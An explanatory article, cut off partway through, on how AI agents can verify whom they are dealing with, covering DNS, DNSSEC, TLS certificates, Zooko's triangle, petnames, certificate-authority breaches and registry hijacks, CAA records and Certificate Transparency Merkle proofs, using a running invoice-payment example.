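# Verifying who an AI agent is dealing with: lessons from internet names and certificates

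## Names, keys and the things they refer to

Identity verification on the internet means establishing that a machine, organisation or account is the one somebody had in mind. In 1983, engineers published the first design for the Domain Name System, which turns names such as wikipedia.org into network addresses. Since then they have added digital certificates, signed name records, public logs of certificates and other mechanisms, some of which were widely adopted while others were abandoned. They built these for people, browsers and mail servers, but AI agents now depend on them too. An agent here is an AI model that takes actions on someone's behalf through tools such as a browser, a command shell or a payment service. Each action has a target, and the agent usually has only a name to identify it.

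### From a phrase to a bank account

Suppose a user types "pay the Acme invoice" to an agent that can read her mail, open web pages and send money from her firm's account. Acme is a supplier with a website at acme.example. Five links connect the phrase to the money, and any of them can be false.

| Link | What happens if it is false |
| --- | --- |
| Phrase to company | The user meant Acme Tools and the agent pays Acme Catering. Later checks all succeed, because they all concern the wrong company. |
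| Company to domain | The agent opens acme-billing.example, which a thief registered last week. The connection is encrypted and the thief's certificate is valid for that name. |
| Domain to network address | A forged reply to the address lookup sends the agent's traffic to the thief's machine. |
| Address to server key | A thief sitting between the agent and Acme's server substitutes his own key. He can then read the traffic and change the account number on the page. |
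| Company to bank account | The invoice is real except for the account number, which a thief has altered. Acme's domain, server and keys are all in order, and the money is gone. |

An agent doesn't have to use all five. If it pays straight from a PDF attached to an email, it never connects to Acme's website, so the security of Acme's server doesn't affect where the money goes.

A *name* is any string or phrase that picks something out, such as "Acme", acme.example, a network address or an account number. The *referent* is the person, organisation, server, package or account that the name in the instruction is meant to pick out. A *binding* is a claim that a name belongs to a particular key, machine, organisation or account, and the *relying party* is whoever checks a binding and acts on the result. Different parties do this at different points. For instance, networking software checks the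 server's key, but the agent has to work out which Acme the user buys from, because the software doesn't have that information.

Authentication establishes who or what a party is, and authorisation settles what that party may do. Acme can authenticate itself beyond doubt and still have no right to £48,000 for an order of £4,800. Likewise the agent can prove which agent it is without showing that the user let it spend anything. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, judge authentication the more mature of the two for agents. They divide an agent's identity into four kinds:

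- the model, meaning its trained weights;
- the configured agent, with its instructions, tools and credentials;
- the workload, meaning the particular process running at this moment;
- the delegated authority that the agent carries from a person or organisation.

A workload credential proves that a trusted process is at the other end of the connection, but it does not guarantee what that process will do next.

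All four kinds describe the agent that is acting, and help Acme or the bank decide whether to deal with it. The user worried about the invoice needs the opposite check, which is whether her agent is dealing with Acme. A single protocol can make both checks, but either can succeed without the other. For example, an ordinary web connection authenticates the server but not the client.

### From a shared file to the Domain Name System

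On the early internet, a single text file, HOSTS.TXT, held the bindings between host names and addresses. The Network Information Center at SRI, a Californian research institute, maintained the file, and other machines copied it. By November 1983 its size and the frequency of its updates were "near the limit of manageability", according to *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1983), the first specification of the replacement. The revised specification, also titled *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987), explains that the traffic needed to distribute a new version grew with the square of the number of hosts. With ten times as many hosts, the file is ten times as long and ten times as many machines fetch it. Organisations that ran their own local networks also had to wait for the Center to update the file before anyone else could see their changes.

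The Domain Name System (DNS) replaced the HOSTS.TXT file with a tree of names, and split control of the tree among the organisations that used it. Each organisation runs a *zone*, a connected piece of the tree, and can delegate parts of its zone to others. *Development of the Domain Name System* (Mockapetris and Dunlap, 1988) gives the example of ISI.EDU, which became a separate zone when the owner of EDU agreed to delegate it. The holder of ISI.EDU could then add names below it without asking anyone, although the owner of EDU kept control of the delegation itself. The paper also cites a 1987 measurement that found about 5,500 host names in HOSTS.TXT and more than 20,000 in the DNS.

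When the agent needs the address of www.acme.example, its machine passes the question to a *resolver*, a program that finds the answer on behalf of others. A resolver with nothing in store starts at the top of the tree:

1. It sends the question to a root server. The root server does not hold the address, and replies with a referral to the servers for the top-level domain, here "example".
2. It sends the same question to one of those servers, which replies with a referral to the servers for the zone acme.example.
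3. It asks one of Acme's servers, which holds the zone and returns the address.

The resolver keeps the answer for a period that the zone's administrator sets. Mockapetris and Dunlap give two days as the recommended period for host names.

Some early DNS design choices still matter for anyone who relies on a name. Mockapetris ranked access to information above guarantees of consistency, so a resolver that could not get an update would usually keep using the old data. Security engineers call it *failing open* when a system proceeds even though a check cannot finish, and *failing closed* when it stops. The designers also left the meaning of names to the people using them. Mockapetris and Dunlap write that, by default, the data attached to a name is the only definite guide to what it represents. Nothing in the DNS tree ties the label "acme" to any company called Acme. The original DNS replies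 also carried no signature, so an attacker whose plausible false reply reached the resolver before the true one could redirect everyone who used that resolver until the stored answer expired.

### Keys, certificates and TLS

The repair for forged replies, and for impostor servers, rests on digital signatures. The owner generates a pair of numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. In RSA, one of the older schemes, the public key is a pair (n, e) and the private key is a number d. To sign a message m, the owner first reduces it to a short fixed-length value H(m) with a hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two messages that give the same value. The signature is then s = H(m)^d mod n. Anyone can check that s^e mod n equals H(m), but without d nobody knows a practical way to produce s when the key is long enough. (Real systems add padding, which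 this leaves out.)

A client can test whether a server holds a private key by sending it a fresh random number and asking for a signature over data that includes that number. A correct signature shows that something with access to the private key computed it just now, because a signature recorded earlier would cover a different number. This test, called proof of possession, does not establish whose key it is.

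A *certificate* is a signed statement that binds a name to a public key for a limited time. A web server's certificate contains the domain names it covers, the public key, a start and end date, the issuer's name, a serial number, the uses the issuer permits for the key, and the issuer's signature over all of these. Some certificates also give an organisation's legal name. Servers send their certificates to every visitor, so anyone can copy one, but they can't use the copy to impersonate the server without its private key.

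The issuer is normally a *certificate authority* (CA), an organisation whose signature relying parties accept. In most cases the CA has checked only that the applicant controls the domain. Browser and operating-system makers decide through *root programs* which CAs their software trusts, and they ship those CAs' public keys with the software. A CA typically uses its root key to certify an intermediate key, and the intermediate key to sign customers' certificates. The client therefore follows a short chain of signatures from Acme's certificate to a key it already has.

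Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, puts these pieces together. In its current version the client opens with a random number, its half of a key exchange and, usually, the name of the site it wants. The server replies with its own half, its certificate chain, and a signature over the whole exchange so far. The client then checks that

- the chain ends at a root it trusts;
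- the dates are current;
- the certificate covers the name the client asked for;
- the signature matches the public key in the certificate.

If all of that holds, the two sides derive shared secret keys and encrypt everything afterwards.

In the invoice example, TLS protects the link from address to key and mostly makes up for a false link from domain to address. A forged DNS reply can send the agent to the thief's machine, but the connection fails because the thief cannot sign with the private key that matches Acme's certificate. He would need his own certificate for acme.example, which would mean fooling or corrupting a CA. TLS cannot detect that the agent started with the wrong name. The client compares the certificate with the name it asked for, so if the agent asked for acme-billing.example, the thief's certificate for that domain will match.

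### How DNSSEC signs a chain of records

TLS protects a connection. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to the DNS, protects the records themselves, by adding signatures that let a resolver detect forged answers. Arends, Austein and colleagues (2005), in *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements*, describe the record types involved. A DNSKEY record holds a zone's public key. An RRSIG record holds a signature over a set of other records. A DS record sits in the parent zone and holds a hash of the child zone's key. They write the usual chain as

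DNSKEY → [DS → DNSKEY]* → records

where the asterisk means that the bracketed step repeats as many times as there are delegations, or not at all.

To check Acme's address, the resolver starts with the root zone's public key, called the *trust anchor*, which its operator or software maker has installed in advance. It uses this key to verify the root's keys and the root's signature on the DS record for "example". It then fetches the key for "example", hashes it, and compares the result with the DS record. If they match, it uses that key to verify the DS record for acme.example, checks Acme's key in the same way, and finally verifies Acme's signature on the address. If an attacker changes the address, Acme's signature no longer verifies. If he re-signs the address with his own key, that key doesn't match the hash in the parent zone. If he changes the hash, the parent's signature no longer verifies.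 The same checks apply at each level up to the preinstalled root key, which he cannot replace. Zones also sign statements about the gaps between their names, so the resolver can detect a forged reply that a name does not exist.

The signing key belongs to the zone and not to any one server, so it doesn't matter which machine delivered the records. DNSSEC does not hide the records or protect against attacks that overwhelm a server. Many devices also leave verification to a resolver elsewhere on the network. This is a weak point, and Arends and colleagues call for a secure channel between the device and the resolver. An agent on such a device gets whatever protection the resolver and that channel provide.

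Everything depends on the root key, so changing it is delicate. At ceremonies held about four times a year, the root's key-signing key signs a set of working keys, which sign the root zone for three months at a time. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which coordinates the root, lists these ceremonies in *Root KSK Ceremonies*. Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for two of the organisations responsible, recount in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that operators first signed the root in 2010 and planned the first change of key for October 2017. They postponed it for a year because signals from resolvers suggested that some did not have the new key. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* records that the second change took effect on 11 October 2026, after the new key had been public since January 2025.

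Most resolvers automatically accept a new root key after finding it in the root zone, validly signed by the old key, for 30 days. According to Wessels and Arends's figures, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the new key about 500 days after it was published. A validating resolver without the new key fails closed, so it can't look up any names. JPRS, the Japanese domain registry, reported in its notice *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN, which oversees the root, had announced that the October change went to plan and that it was assessing reports of affected systems.

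Hoffman's *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)* designates DNSSEC as the best current practice for authenticating the origin of DNS data, although many zones still don't use it. Signed DNS records can also hold more than addresses. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) outlines a scheme called DANE, in which a zone publishes a hash of its server's certificate in the DNS so that clients can check the server's key.

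### Zooko's conjecture

With both DNSSEC and certificates, somebody at the top decides who holds which name. Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn suspected that this was unavoidable for names people can remember. In *Names*, Zooko (2001) conjectured that no naming system can be *distributed*, be *secure* and have names that humans can use, all at once. Distributed means that no central authority controls the system. Secure means that no attacker can force a lookup to return an incorrect value, where some universal policy of name ownership defines "incorrect". The idea became known as Zooko's triangle.

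His argument starts from names that a relying party can check alone. If the name is the hash of a file, anyone who has the file can compute the hash and compare. If the name contains a public key, a signature shows whether the holder of that key approved the content. These names need no authority, but nobody can remember them or easily read them out over the telephone. A short, meaningful name such as "acme" can't be checked this way, so someone has to say whose it is. Squishy Computer's *Cheating Zooko's Triangle?* attributes the difficulty to scarcity, since many people want the same good name and somebody has to settle the dispute.

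Zooko admitted he had no proof. He invited readers to prove him wrong and asked them to start by stating the ownership policy their system would enforce.

Zooko classes the DNS as secure, memorable and centralised. Finch (2012) objects that a centralised system was never secure, because a central authority can take a name away or give it to someone else, which is in effect an attack on the tie between the name and its referent. This need not follow on Zooko's definition, since a reassignment that the ownership policy allows produces a "correct" answer. But suppose Acme forgets to renew acme.example and a stranger buys it. Every lookup returns the right address under the rules of the DNS, with valid DNSSEC signatures, and the user's invoice still goes to the wrong party. For somebody paying a bill, Finch's sense of "secure" is more useful. A paper that the security writer Bruce Schneier excerpted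 in *Petnames* (2006) denies that domain names are secure at all, citing the rise of phishing. Phishing often works without a forged lookup or a reassignment, because the attacker's name only has to look right to the victim.

#### Petnames

One reply to the conjecture is to use different kinds of names for different purposes. A *petname* is a private name that a user assigns to a key or another unique identifier. Lemmer-Webber, Miller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Petnames* that a phone's contact list nearly works this way already, where the screen shows "Mom", the network uses the number, and no one supposes that "Mom" means the same person on every phone. They add *edge names*, which come from someone the user already knows, as in "Uncle Bob ⇒ Sarah Smith", and *proposed names*, which arrive with a message or call and don't prove who it is from. In their example, a man who has already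 dealt with one branch of a pizza chain gets a call from another, and his phone displays the caller as "Pizza Piano.2" because the name is only proposed.

They also discuss paypa1.com, which has the digit 1 in place of the letter l. A user who has saved the real site under her own label would see that label only at the real site. For the invoice, the table would hold "Acme" alongside the domain, key and bank account that the user confirmed when she first did business with the company. A PDF with a different account number would not match, however convincing its letterhead.

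Zooko had proposed much the same in 2001, with a "computer agent" (he meant an ordinary local program) translating between keys and readable names. He acknowledged that people cannot speak such names to each other or print them on a billboard, because my "Acme" means nothing on your machine. The combination gives a user all three properties, though no single name has all of them. If a user saves the thief's key as "Acme" by mistake, the software will keep showing it as "Acme". There is little evidence on whether people would put up with the system. The 2006 excerpt mentions informal experiments, and the Firefox extension that Lemmer-Webber and colleagues take as their model for browsers is defunct.

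#### Names on a blockchain

Namecoin, which began in 2011, directly challenges the conjecture. It records names in a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy and extend under shared rules. The first person to register an unclaimed name owns it, and only a signature from the owner's private key can update or transfer it. This first-come, first-served rule meets Zooko's demand for an explicit ownership policy. The names are memorable, and no registry can take them back. If security means only that lookups obey the policy, Namecoin seems to have all three properties, as long as no attacker gains control of most of the computing power that extends the ledger.

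But registration does not depend on whom the name refers to. Whoever registers "acme" first gets it, and if that is a speculator or a thief, the real Acme cannot turn to a registry or court with the power to order a change to the ledger. An owner who loses the private key eventually loses the name, and one whose key is stolen has nobody to appeal to. The relying party also has to read the ledger, either by keeping a copy, by verifying proofs drawn from it, or by trusting a server that does one of these.

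Lemmer-Webber and colleagues would treat both Namecoin and the DNS as sources of edge names, which a user may consult and then overrule with her own label. But when she first pays Acme, her table is empty, so she has to rely on another party to tell her which key or account is the right one. For a server's key on the web, that party is usually a certificate authority.

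## Certificate authorities and how they have failed

When a client first connects to a server, it has no record to compare the server's key with. It relies on *third-party vouching*, in which a third party whose public key the client already holds signs a statement that a binding is true, and the client accepts the binding without being able to check it for itself. On the web, the third party is a certificate authority (CA). According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), the most important thing a CA asserts is which key belongs to which hostname.

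A CA's signature is reliable only if nobody else can get the CA's systems to produce it and the CA had sound evidence for what it signed. In 2011 intruders got two CAs' systems to sign certificates that the CAs had never approved. In 2026 attackers falsified the evidence instead, and CAs that seem to have followed every rule signed certificates for the wrong people.

### How a CA checks control of a domain

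Many CAs deal with applicants automatically, through a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment). The name has nothing to do with the Acme of the invoice. Suppose that supplier's web server needs a certificate for acme.example. A program on the server goes through these steps:

1. It generates an account key pair and registers the public key with the CA. It signs all its later requests with the private key.
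2. It places an order, which lists the names it wants on the certificate.
3. The CA replies with a choice of challenges for each name. Each challenge contains a random token that nobody could have guessed.
4. The program answers one of them. It can publish a small file at a fixed path on the website, or a text record in the DNS under _acme-challenge.acme.example.
5. The CA fetches the file or the record and compares it with the value it expects.
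6. The program generates another key pair, for the certificate itself. It sends the new public key to the CA in a request signed with the new private key.
7. The CA signs the certificate, and the program downloads and installs it.

The file in step 4 contains the token followed by a hash of the account's public key. The DNS record contains a hash of that whole string. Including the account key stops a thief from reusing an answer he finds on Acme's site, because the CA would expect a different value for his account.

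At no point does the CA ask what company it is dealing with. This is *domain validation*: a test that the applicant controls the domain name, whoever the applicant is. (Extended validation, a more expensive product, adds a check of the organisation's legal identity.)

*Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 90 days of one large CA's logs from 2024 and found that 68% of domains passed validation by the website method and 30.8% by the DNS method. In the website method, the CA normally fetches the file over an unencrypted connection because a new site has no certificate yet. DNS replies are also unprotected unless the domain uses DNSSEC. The CA therefore bases a certificate meant to protect connections from tampering on evidence that may have crossed the network unprotected.

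Another weakness is that anyone in the world can order a certificate for any name (Ristić, 2026, *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*). The CA does not authenticate the person who asks, so security depends entirely on the challenge. Some older tests were even weaker. CAs used to look up a domain's contact details in the public WHOIS registration records or send an email to a contact address, methods that Google says the industry is now retiring.

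### How a client checks the chain

When the agent's software connects to acme.example, it follows the signatures from the server's certificate up to a root in its store. At each step it matches the issuer named on one certificate to the owner of the next, and verifies the signature with that owner's public key. It also checks that every certificate above the server's own has a flag marking its owner as a CA. Without this check, Acme could use its ordinary certificate to sign one for a bank. Internet Explorer omitted the check until a researcher exposed the flaw in 2002.

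Other fields limit the uses of each key and sometimes the names that a CA in the path may certify, and the client enforces these limits along with the dates. Finally, the client checks that the certificate covers the name it asked for. A wildcard such as \*.acme.example covers www.acme.example but not acme.example itself. Some clients also look for signs that the CA has revoked the certificate or published it in a log. None of these checks shows whether Acme chose this CA.

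### Any CA can certify any name

Even if Acme buys its certificates from a very careful CA, clients will still accept a certificate for acme.example from any other CA in their store, unless that CA is under a special restriction. Cimaszewski and colleagues count roughly 60 commercial CAs and point out that an attacker can pick the weakest. This also reduces each CA's incentive to improve. *F-PKI* (2021) argues that a CA that develops a stricter test can't make its customers much safer, because any vulnerable competitor can issue certificates for the same domains.

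Some made-up numbers give a feel for the size of the problem. Say there are n CAs, each with a chance p of a serious failure in a given year, and that they fail independently. The chance that at least one of them fails is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a client trusts 50 CAs and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. A single CA would fail once in a thousand years on average, but the client would face a failure about once every twenty years. Over ten years, the chance of at least one failure is about 39%.

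Real CAs are not equally careful. If one of the 50 has a 3% yearly chance of failure and the rest stay at 0.1%, the total risk rises to 7.6%. Halving the risk at the 49 good ones would lower the total to 5.3%, while removing the bad one would lower it to 4.8%. Root programs matter in large part because they let a browser maker stop trusting a bad CA, while Acme can't do anything about a CA it has never dealt with.

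### Comodo and DigiNotar

In 2011 Comodo, one of the largest CAs, let resellers check applicants on its behalf and request certificates through its system. On 15 March someone used the login of a reseller in southern Europe to request nine certificates, and Comodo's system signed them. They covered seven names, including mail.google.com, login.yahoo.com, login.skype.com and addons.mozilla.org, the site that supplies Firefox extensions. Comodo discovered the intrusion quickly and revoked all nine. It traced the attack mainly to network addresses in Iran. It saw only one of the certificates, for login.yahoo.com, on a live server, and there are no known victims.

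Browser makers quietly added the certificates' serial numbers to the blocklists in their software. Jacob Appelbaum, a developer at the Tor Project, spotted the changes in the published source code and worked out that a CA had been compromised. Comodo confirmed it about a week after the attack. Someone calling himself ComodoHacker then posted a message saying that he was a 21-year-old Iranian working alone, and that he had found the reseller's password in a program file on its server.

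DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that also served the Dutch government, suffered a much deeper breach. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated it, dated the first intrusion to 17 June 2011. The intruder got in through poorly maintained public web servers and worked towards the machines that issued certificates. Those machines all belonged to one Windows domain, so one administrator's login opened all of them. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware modules designed never to reveal them, but the intruder could use a key without copying it by sending his own requests to a module that was switched on and ready to sign.

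From 10 July the intruder made at least 531 false certificates, including a wildcard for \*.google.com. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the ones it found, but it missed the Google certificate and told neither the browser makers nor the public. During August, somebody able to divert internet traffic in Iran used that certificate to impersonate Google, which exposed people's passwords and Gmail messages. Fox-IT could estimate the scale because many browsers check with the issuing CA whether a certificate is still valid. DigiNotar's servers had received these requests for the false Google certificate from around 300,000 network addresses, the great majority in Iran.

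The DigiNotar attack ended because a man in Iran wrote on a Google help forum in late August that Chrome showed a certificate warning when he tried to open Gmail. Google had built into Chrome a list of the keys it should accept for Google's own sites, so Chrome rejected the DigiNotar certificate even though it passed every ordinary check. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their trusted roots within days, the Dutch government took over its operations, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September.

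### Three captured registries

A registry runs the servers for a whole top-level domain. During a DNS lookup, these servers refer the resolver to the right zone, so whoever controls them can send the resolver to the wrong one.

In September 2026 attackers compromised the country-code registries of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), they changed authoritative DNS records and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations' domains. Google's systems were not involved. The attackers could order a certificate for google.com.gh, receive a token from the CA and publish the answer on their own server. The CA's resolver followed the altered records to that server, where the CA found the value it expected.

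Public certificate logs made it possible to reconstruct what happened. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the publication iTnews identified 32 certificates by comparing the logs with Chrome's blocklist. The attackers obtained them on 22 September for .gh, 25 September for .sl and 27 September for .as, with most of each group issued within about 90 minutes. The issuers included Let's Encrypt, Sectigo's ZeroSSL service and Cloudflare's CA.

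The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) lists 12 certificates for Google and YouTube names, 11 from Let's Encrypt and one from ZeroSSL. They cover seven domains, with a wildcard for each. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains*, based on its own search of the certificate logs, gives the same issuers and dates. The CAs eventually revoked all 12. According to the times in The Hacker News, the ZeroSSL certificate stayed valid for 34 hours after it first appeared in a log, and some of the .sl certificates stayed valid for more than six and a half days.

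Google also blocked the certificates in Chrome. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google warned it might not have found every affected domain and that its blocks do not reliably protect people who use other software. The blocks therefore do not reliably protect an agent that fetches pages with a command-line tool or a programming library.

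Google said it had no reason to believe that the CAs had done anything wrong. The question of blame had already come up in 2017, when attackers compromised the registry of Togo (.tg). In the discussion that began with Cater (2017), *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, a Let's Encrypt representative argued that it had not misissued any certificates because validation had succeeded. Comodo found that it had issued certificates covering around 170 names under gouv.tg, the government's part of the domain. It had been rejecting applications for such names until late October, when they suddenly began to pass. Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root program, said the situation was new to her.

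Nick Lamb, a participant in that discussion, explained what accepting Let's Encrypt's position would mean. If a registry is badly run, google.tg belongs to whoever most recently persuaded the registry that it was theirs, and a certificate in that person's name is correct. Customers who dislike this can register their names elsewhere. The alternatives he described were to ban certificates for names under badly run registries, or to have Firefox stop treating those names as secure. Both would harm every honest site in the country concerned. Let's Encrypt did stop issuing certificates for .tg names on 1 November, and resumed two weeks later, after the registry's operator had confirmed the breach and said it had fixed the problem.

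Lamb's first option is consistent and fits what domain validation is meant to guarantee, but it does little to help someone paying a bill. The payer wants to deal with the company that held the name before the hijack and will hold it again afterward, and a certificate obtained during a 90-minute hijack can remain valid for months after the hijack ends.

#### Are the failures independent?

The 4.9% figure assumed that one CA's failure makes no other failure more likely. The 2011 cases cast doubt on this. ComodoHacker claimed responsibility for DigiNotar as well, and Fox-IT found a phrase in a script on DigiNotar's systems that also appeared in his message about Comodo. If each CA still has a 0.1% chance of failing but failures tend to happen together, the chance of at least one failure in a year falls below 4.9%, and years with several failures become more common.

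A captured registry is worse for the model, because it adds a risk that does not come from the CAs at all. Call its yearly chance q. Then

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n

Suppose, again only for illustration, that q is 1%. With 50 CAs, the total is 5.8%. Cutting to one CA would reduce it only to 1.1%, because the remaining CA would still consult the same false records.

The same problem limits proposals to make clients demand certificates from two different CAs. Adding signatures helps much less when all the signers rely on one source. In September 2026 attackers obtained certificates from several CAs by the same method in the same week, and ZeroSSL and Let's Encrypt both issued certificates for google.com.sl. If failures were independent, the chance of two or more CAs among 50 failing in a year would be only about 0.12%. Cimaszewski and colleagues point out that multi-CA designs in general still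 need CAs that can validate domains securely.

### CAA records

Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) lets a domain's owner publish a DNS record that names the CAs allowed to issue for it. A CA must look for the record before it signs. If acme.example has none, the CA tries the parent domain, and so on up the tree, and if it finds none anywhere it may go ahead. The rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree their standards, have made the check compulsory since September 2017, according to Ristić. A strict record for the supplier would look roughly like this:

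`acme.example. CAA 0 issue "ca.example; accounturi=[Acme's account]; validationmethods=dns-01"`

Acme's CAA record allows only one CA to issue certificates for its domain, and only to the company's ACME account, using the DNS method of validation. A thief who requests a certificate from a different account can't get one from that CA, even if he can answer the challenge, provided the CA supports the account restriction. The account and method restrictions are newer than the rest of CAA, and not all CAs have to obey them until March 2027. Until then, a CA that does not support them may ignore them without warning.

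Clients never check CAA records, so a certificate that a CA issues in defiance of one works normally. The scheme also depends on owners setting it up well, and only 13.3% of domains in the 2024 logs had a relevant record. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that even torproject.org, home of the Tor anonymity software, had tied Let's Encrypt to a specific account but authorised DigiCert and GlobalSign with no such condition, so an attacker could have applied to either of them instead.

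A CAA record gives no protection if an attacker forges or suppresses it, so the lookup needs protection as well. When the researchers tested six large CAs, DigiCert and GoDaddy did not validate DNSSEC signatures on these records. Cimaszewski and colleagues took the problem to the CA/Browser Forum, which voted in June 2025 to require validation from March 2026. Validation benefits only domains that sign their records, which were 5.88% of the total in the 2024 data.

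In a registry hijack, the attacker can replace the CAA record along with everything else. Mascellino reports Google's advice that restoring a strict record afterwards is still worthwhile, because CAs reuse a successful validation for a while and let the same account order more certificates without a new challenge. An attacker who passed validation during the hijack could therefore keep ordering certificates after the owner had regained the domain. The CA checks CAA again for later orders, so a record tied to the owner's account will block the attacker's orders, but one that names only the CA won't if the attacker used the same CA. Let's Encrypt also plans to cut the reuse period from 30 days to 7 hours, according to Ristić's newsletter.

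### Validation from several places

Internet networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach, and a network can announce addresses that aren't its own. If it announces Acme's, it receives some of the traffic meant for Acme, possibly including the CA's request for the challenge file. *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers used this method to obtain certificates from five leading CAs, in as little as 35 seconds. Criminals have used it too, and Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry* puts the direct losses from one such attack at about $2 million.

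A CA can guard against false routes by repeating its check from several places on the internet and issuing the certificate only if enough of the results agree. A false route often spreads through only part of the network, so an attacker who fools the check from one place may not fool the others. Let's Encrypt began doing this in February 2020, and the CA/Browser Forum has required it of all publicly trusted CAs since 15 March 2025.

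Cimaszewski and colleagues call the security gain from using several vantage points heuristic, since it depends on where the attacker is. Someone who controls the last stretch of network in front of Acme's server can answer the checks from every vantage point. Someone who controls the registry can be anywhere on the network, because all the vantage points query the registry's servers to find Acme's.

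### Name constraints

A *name constraint* limits the domains that a CA may certify, for example to names under .nl. It is written into the CA's certificate or built into the client. The client enforces it, so it works even if an intruder has complete control of the CA. In 2013, an intermediate under the French government's CA issued certificates for Google domains, and Google then changed Chrome to accept that CA only for French country-code domains.

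Name constraints suit a CA that serves a limited range of domains. Large commercial CAs sell to anyone who owns a domain, so no sensible list could confine them. Name constraints also don't prevent a CA from issuing a false certificate for a name within its permitted range.

None of these repairs was in general use in 2011. The table sets each one against the three incidents as if it had been.

| Repair | Comodo, 2011 | DigiNotar, 2011 | Registries, 2026 |
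| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAA records | Probably would have helped if Comodo's own system had done the check, because the thief had only a reseller's login. | No help. The intruder controlled the systems that would have done the check. | No help during the hijack, some help against later orders. |
| Several vantage points | No help, because Comodo relied on the reseller to check applicants. | No help, because the intruder skipped validation. | No help. Every vantage point would get the same false records. |
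| Name constraints | Little help. Comodo sold certificates worldwide. | A limit to .nl would have made the \*.google.com certificate useless, but it would also have shut out customers with other names. | No help. The issuers serve all domains. |

The 2026 column is discouraging, and DNSSEC improves it only sometimes. On 17 April 2026 attackers hijacked eth.limo, a gateway to sites that use blockchain names, by changing the records that say which servers hold its zone. They did not have the zone's signing key. In *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*, Birge-Lee (2026) explains that validating resolvers had stored the hash of the true key, so they rejected the attackers' answers and returned an error. CAs had been required to validate DNSSEC for only a few weeks, and no false certificate appeared. Birge-Lee drafted that rule, so he is not a neutral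 judge, but he says only that it probably prevented one.

An attacker who runs the registry is better placed, because the registry publishes that hash and he can replace it with a hash of his own key. Cimaszewski and colleagues' security model explicitly excludes compromised parent domains. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* notes that such a change is at least potentially "noisy". Resolvers around the world store the old value for a time, so an owner who keeps checking from outside has a good chance of seeing it change. Acme would then know that something was wrong, though perhaps not before a CA had signed the attacker's certificate.

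### The certificate in the Acme payment

A valid certificate for acme.example secures the link between the server's address and its key. But a thief who tricked a certificate authority earlier, or who controlled the registry for an hour and a half last month, can break even that link.

The links from phrase to company, from company to domain and from company to bank account remain unverified. The thief who registered acme-billing.example controls that domain, so he can complete every step of an ACME order without lying and receive a certificate that no CA has reason to refuse.

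## Public logs of certificates

DigiNotar's false certificate for Google was discovered only because Chrome had a built-in list of Google's own keys. A false certificate for almost any other site would have triggered no warning. *Certificate transparency* is meant to make misissuance visible to everybody. CAs enter their certificates in public logs that anyone can search, and browsers reject certificates that come without evidence that they were logged. This does not prevent misissuance, because logs accept false certificates as readily as genuine ones, and a false certificate works until somebody notices it and has it revoked or blocked.

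The web's logging system is Certificate Transparency (CT). *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a design meant to let anyone audit both the CAs and the logs. It gives log operators no more trust than CAs, because an operator could also make mistakes, or hide an entry on a government's orders.

### A tree of eight certificates

If an operator published a plain list, anyone who wanted to check that the old entries were still there would have to download the whole list again. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by condensing all the entries into one hash. Here is the tree for eight certificates, c1 to c8:

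```
                  R8
           /              \
       h1234              h5678
      /     \            /     \
    h12     h34        h56     h78
    / \     / \        / \     / \
  h1  h2  h3  h4     h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Each hash in the bottom row covers one certificate, so h3 = H(0, c3). Each hash higher up covers the two below it, so h34 = H(1, h3, h4) and h1234 = H(1, h12, h34). The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a certificate. The hash at the top, R8, is the *root*. Changing one character of c3 changes h3, h34, h1234 and R8. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and anyone can keep a copy of the signed statement.

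Suppose a client has c3 and the signed root, and wants proof that c3 is in the tree. The log supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The client then

1. hashes c3 to get h3;
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h34;
3. combines h12 with h34 to get h1234;
4. combines h1234 with h5678 and compares the result with R8.

If the two match, c3 is in the tree, because nobody can feasibly find a different set of inputs that leads to the same root. Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ = 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of two billion entries needs about 31 hashes, since 2³¹ is about 2.15 billion. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is smaller than a kilobyte.

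A similar proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Say somebody saved the root R6 = H(1, h1234, h56) when the log held six certificates. The operator now supplies h1234, h56 and h78. Combining h1234 with h56 gives R6. Combining h56 with h78 gives h5678, and combining h1234 with h5678 gives R8. The same h1234 and h56 produce both roots, so the first six certificates are still in the log, unaltered and in the same order. If the operator had deleted c2, no value of h1234 would produce both roots.

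### From the CA to the browser

When the supplier in the invoice example orders a certificate for acme.example, the logging normally goes like this:

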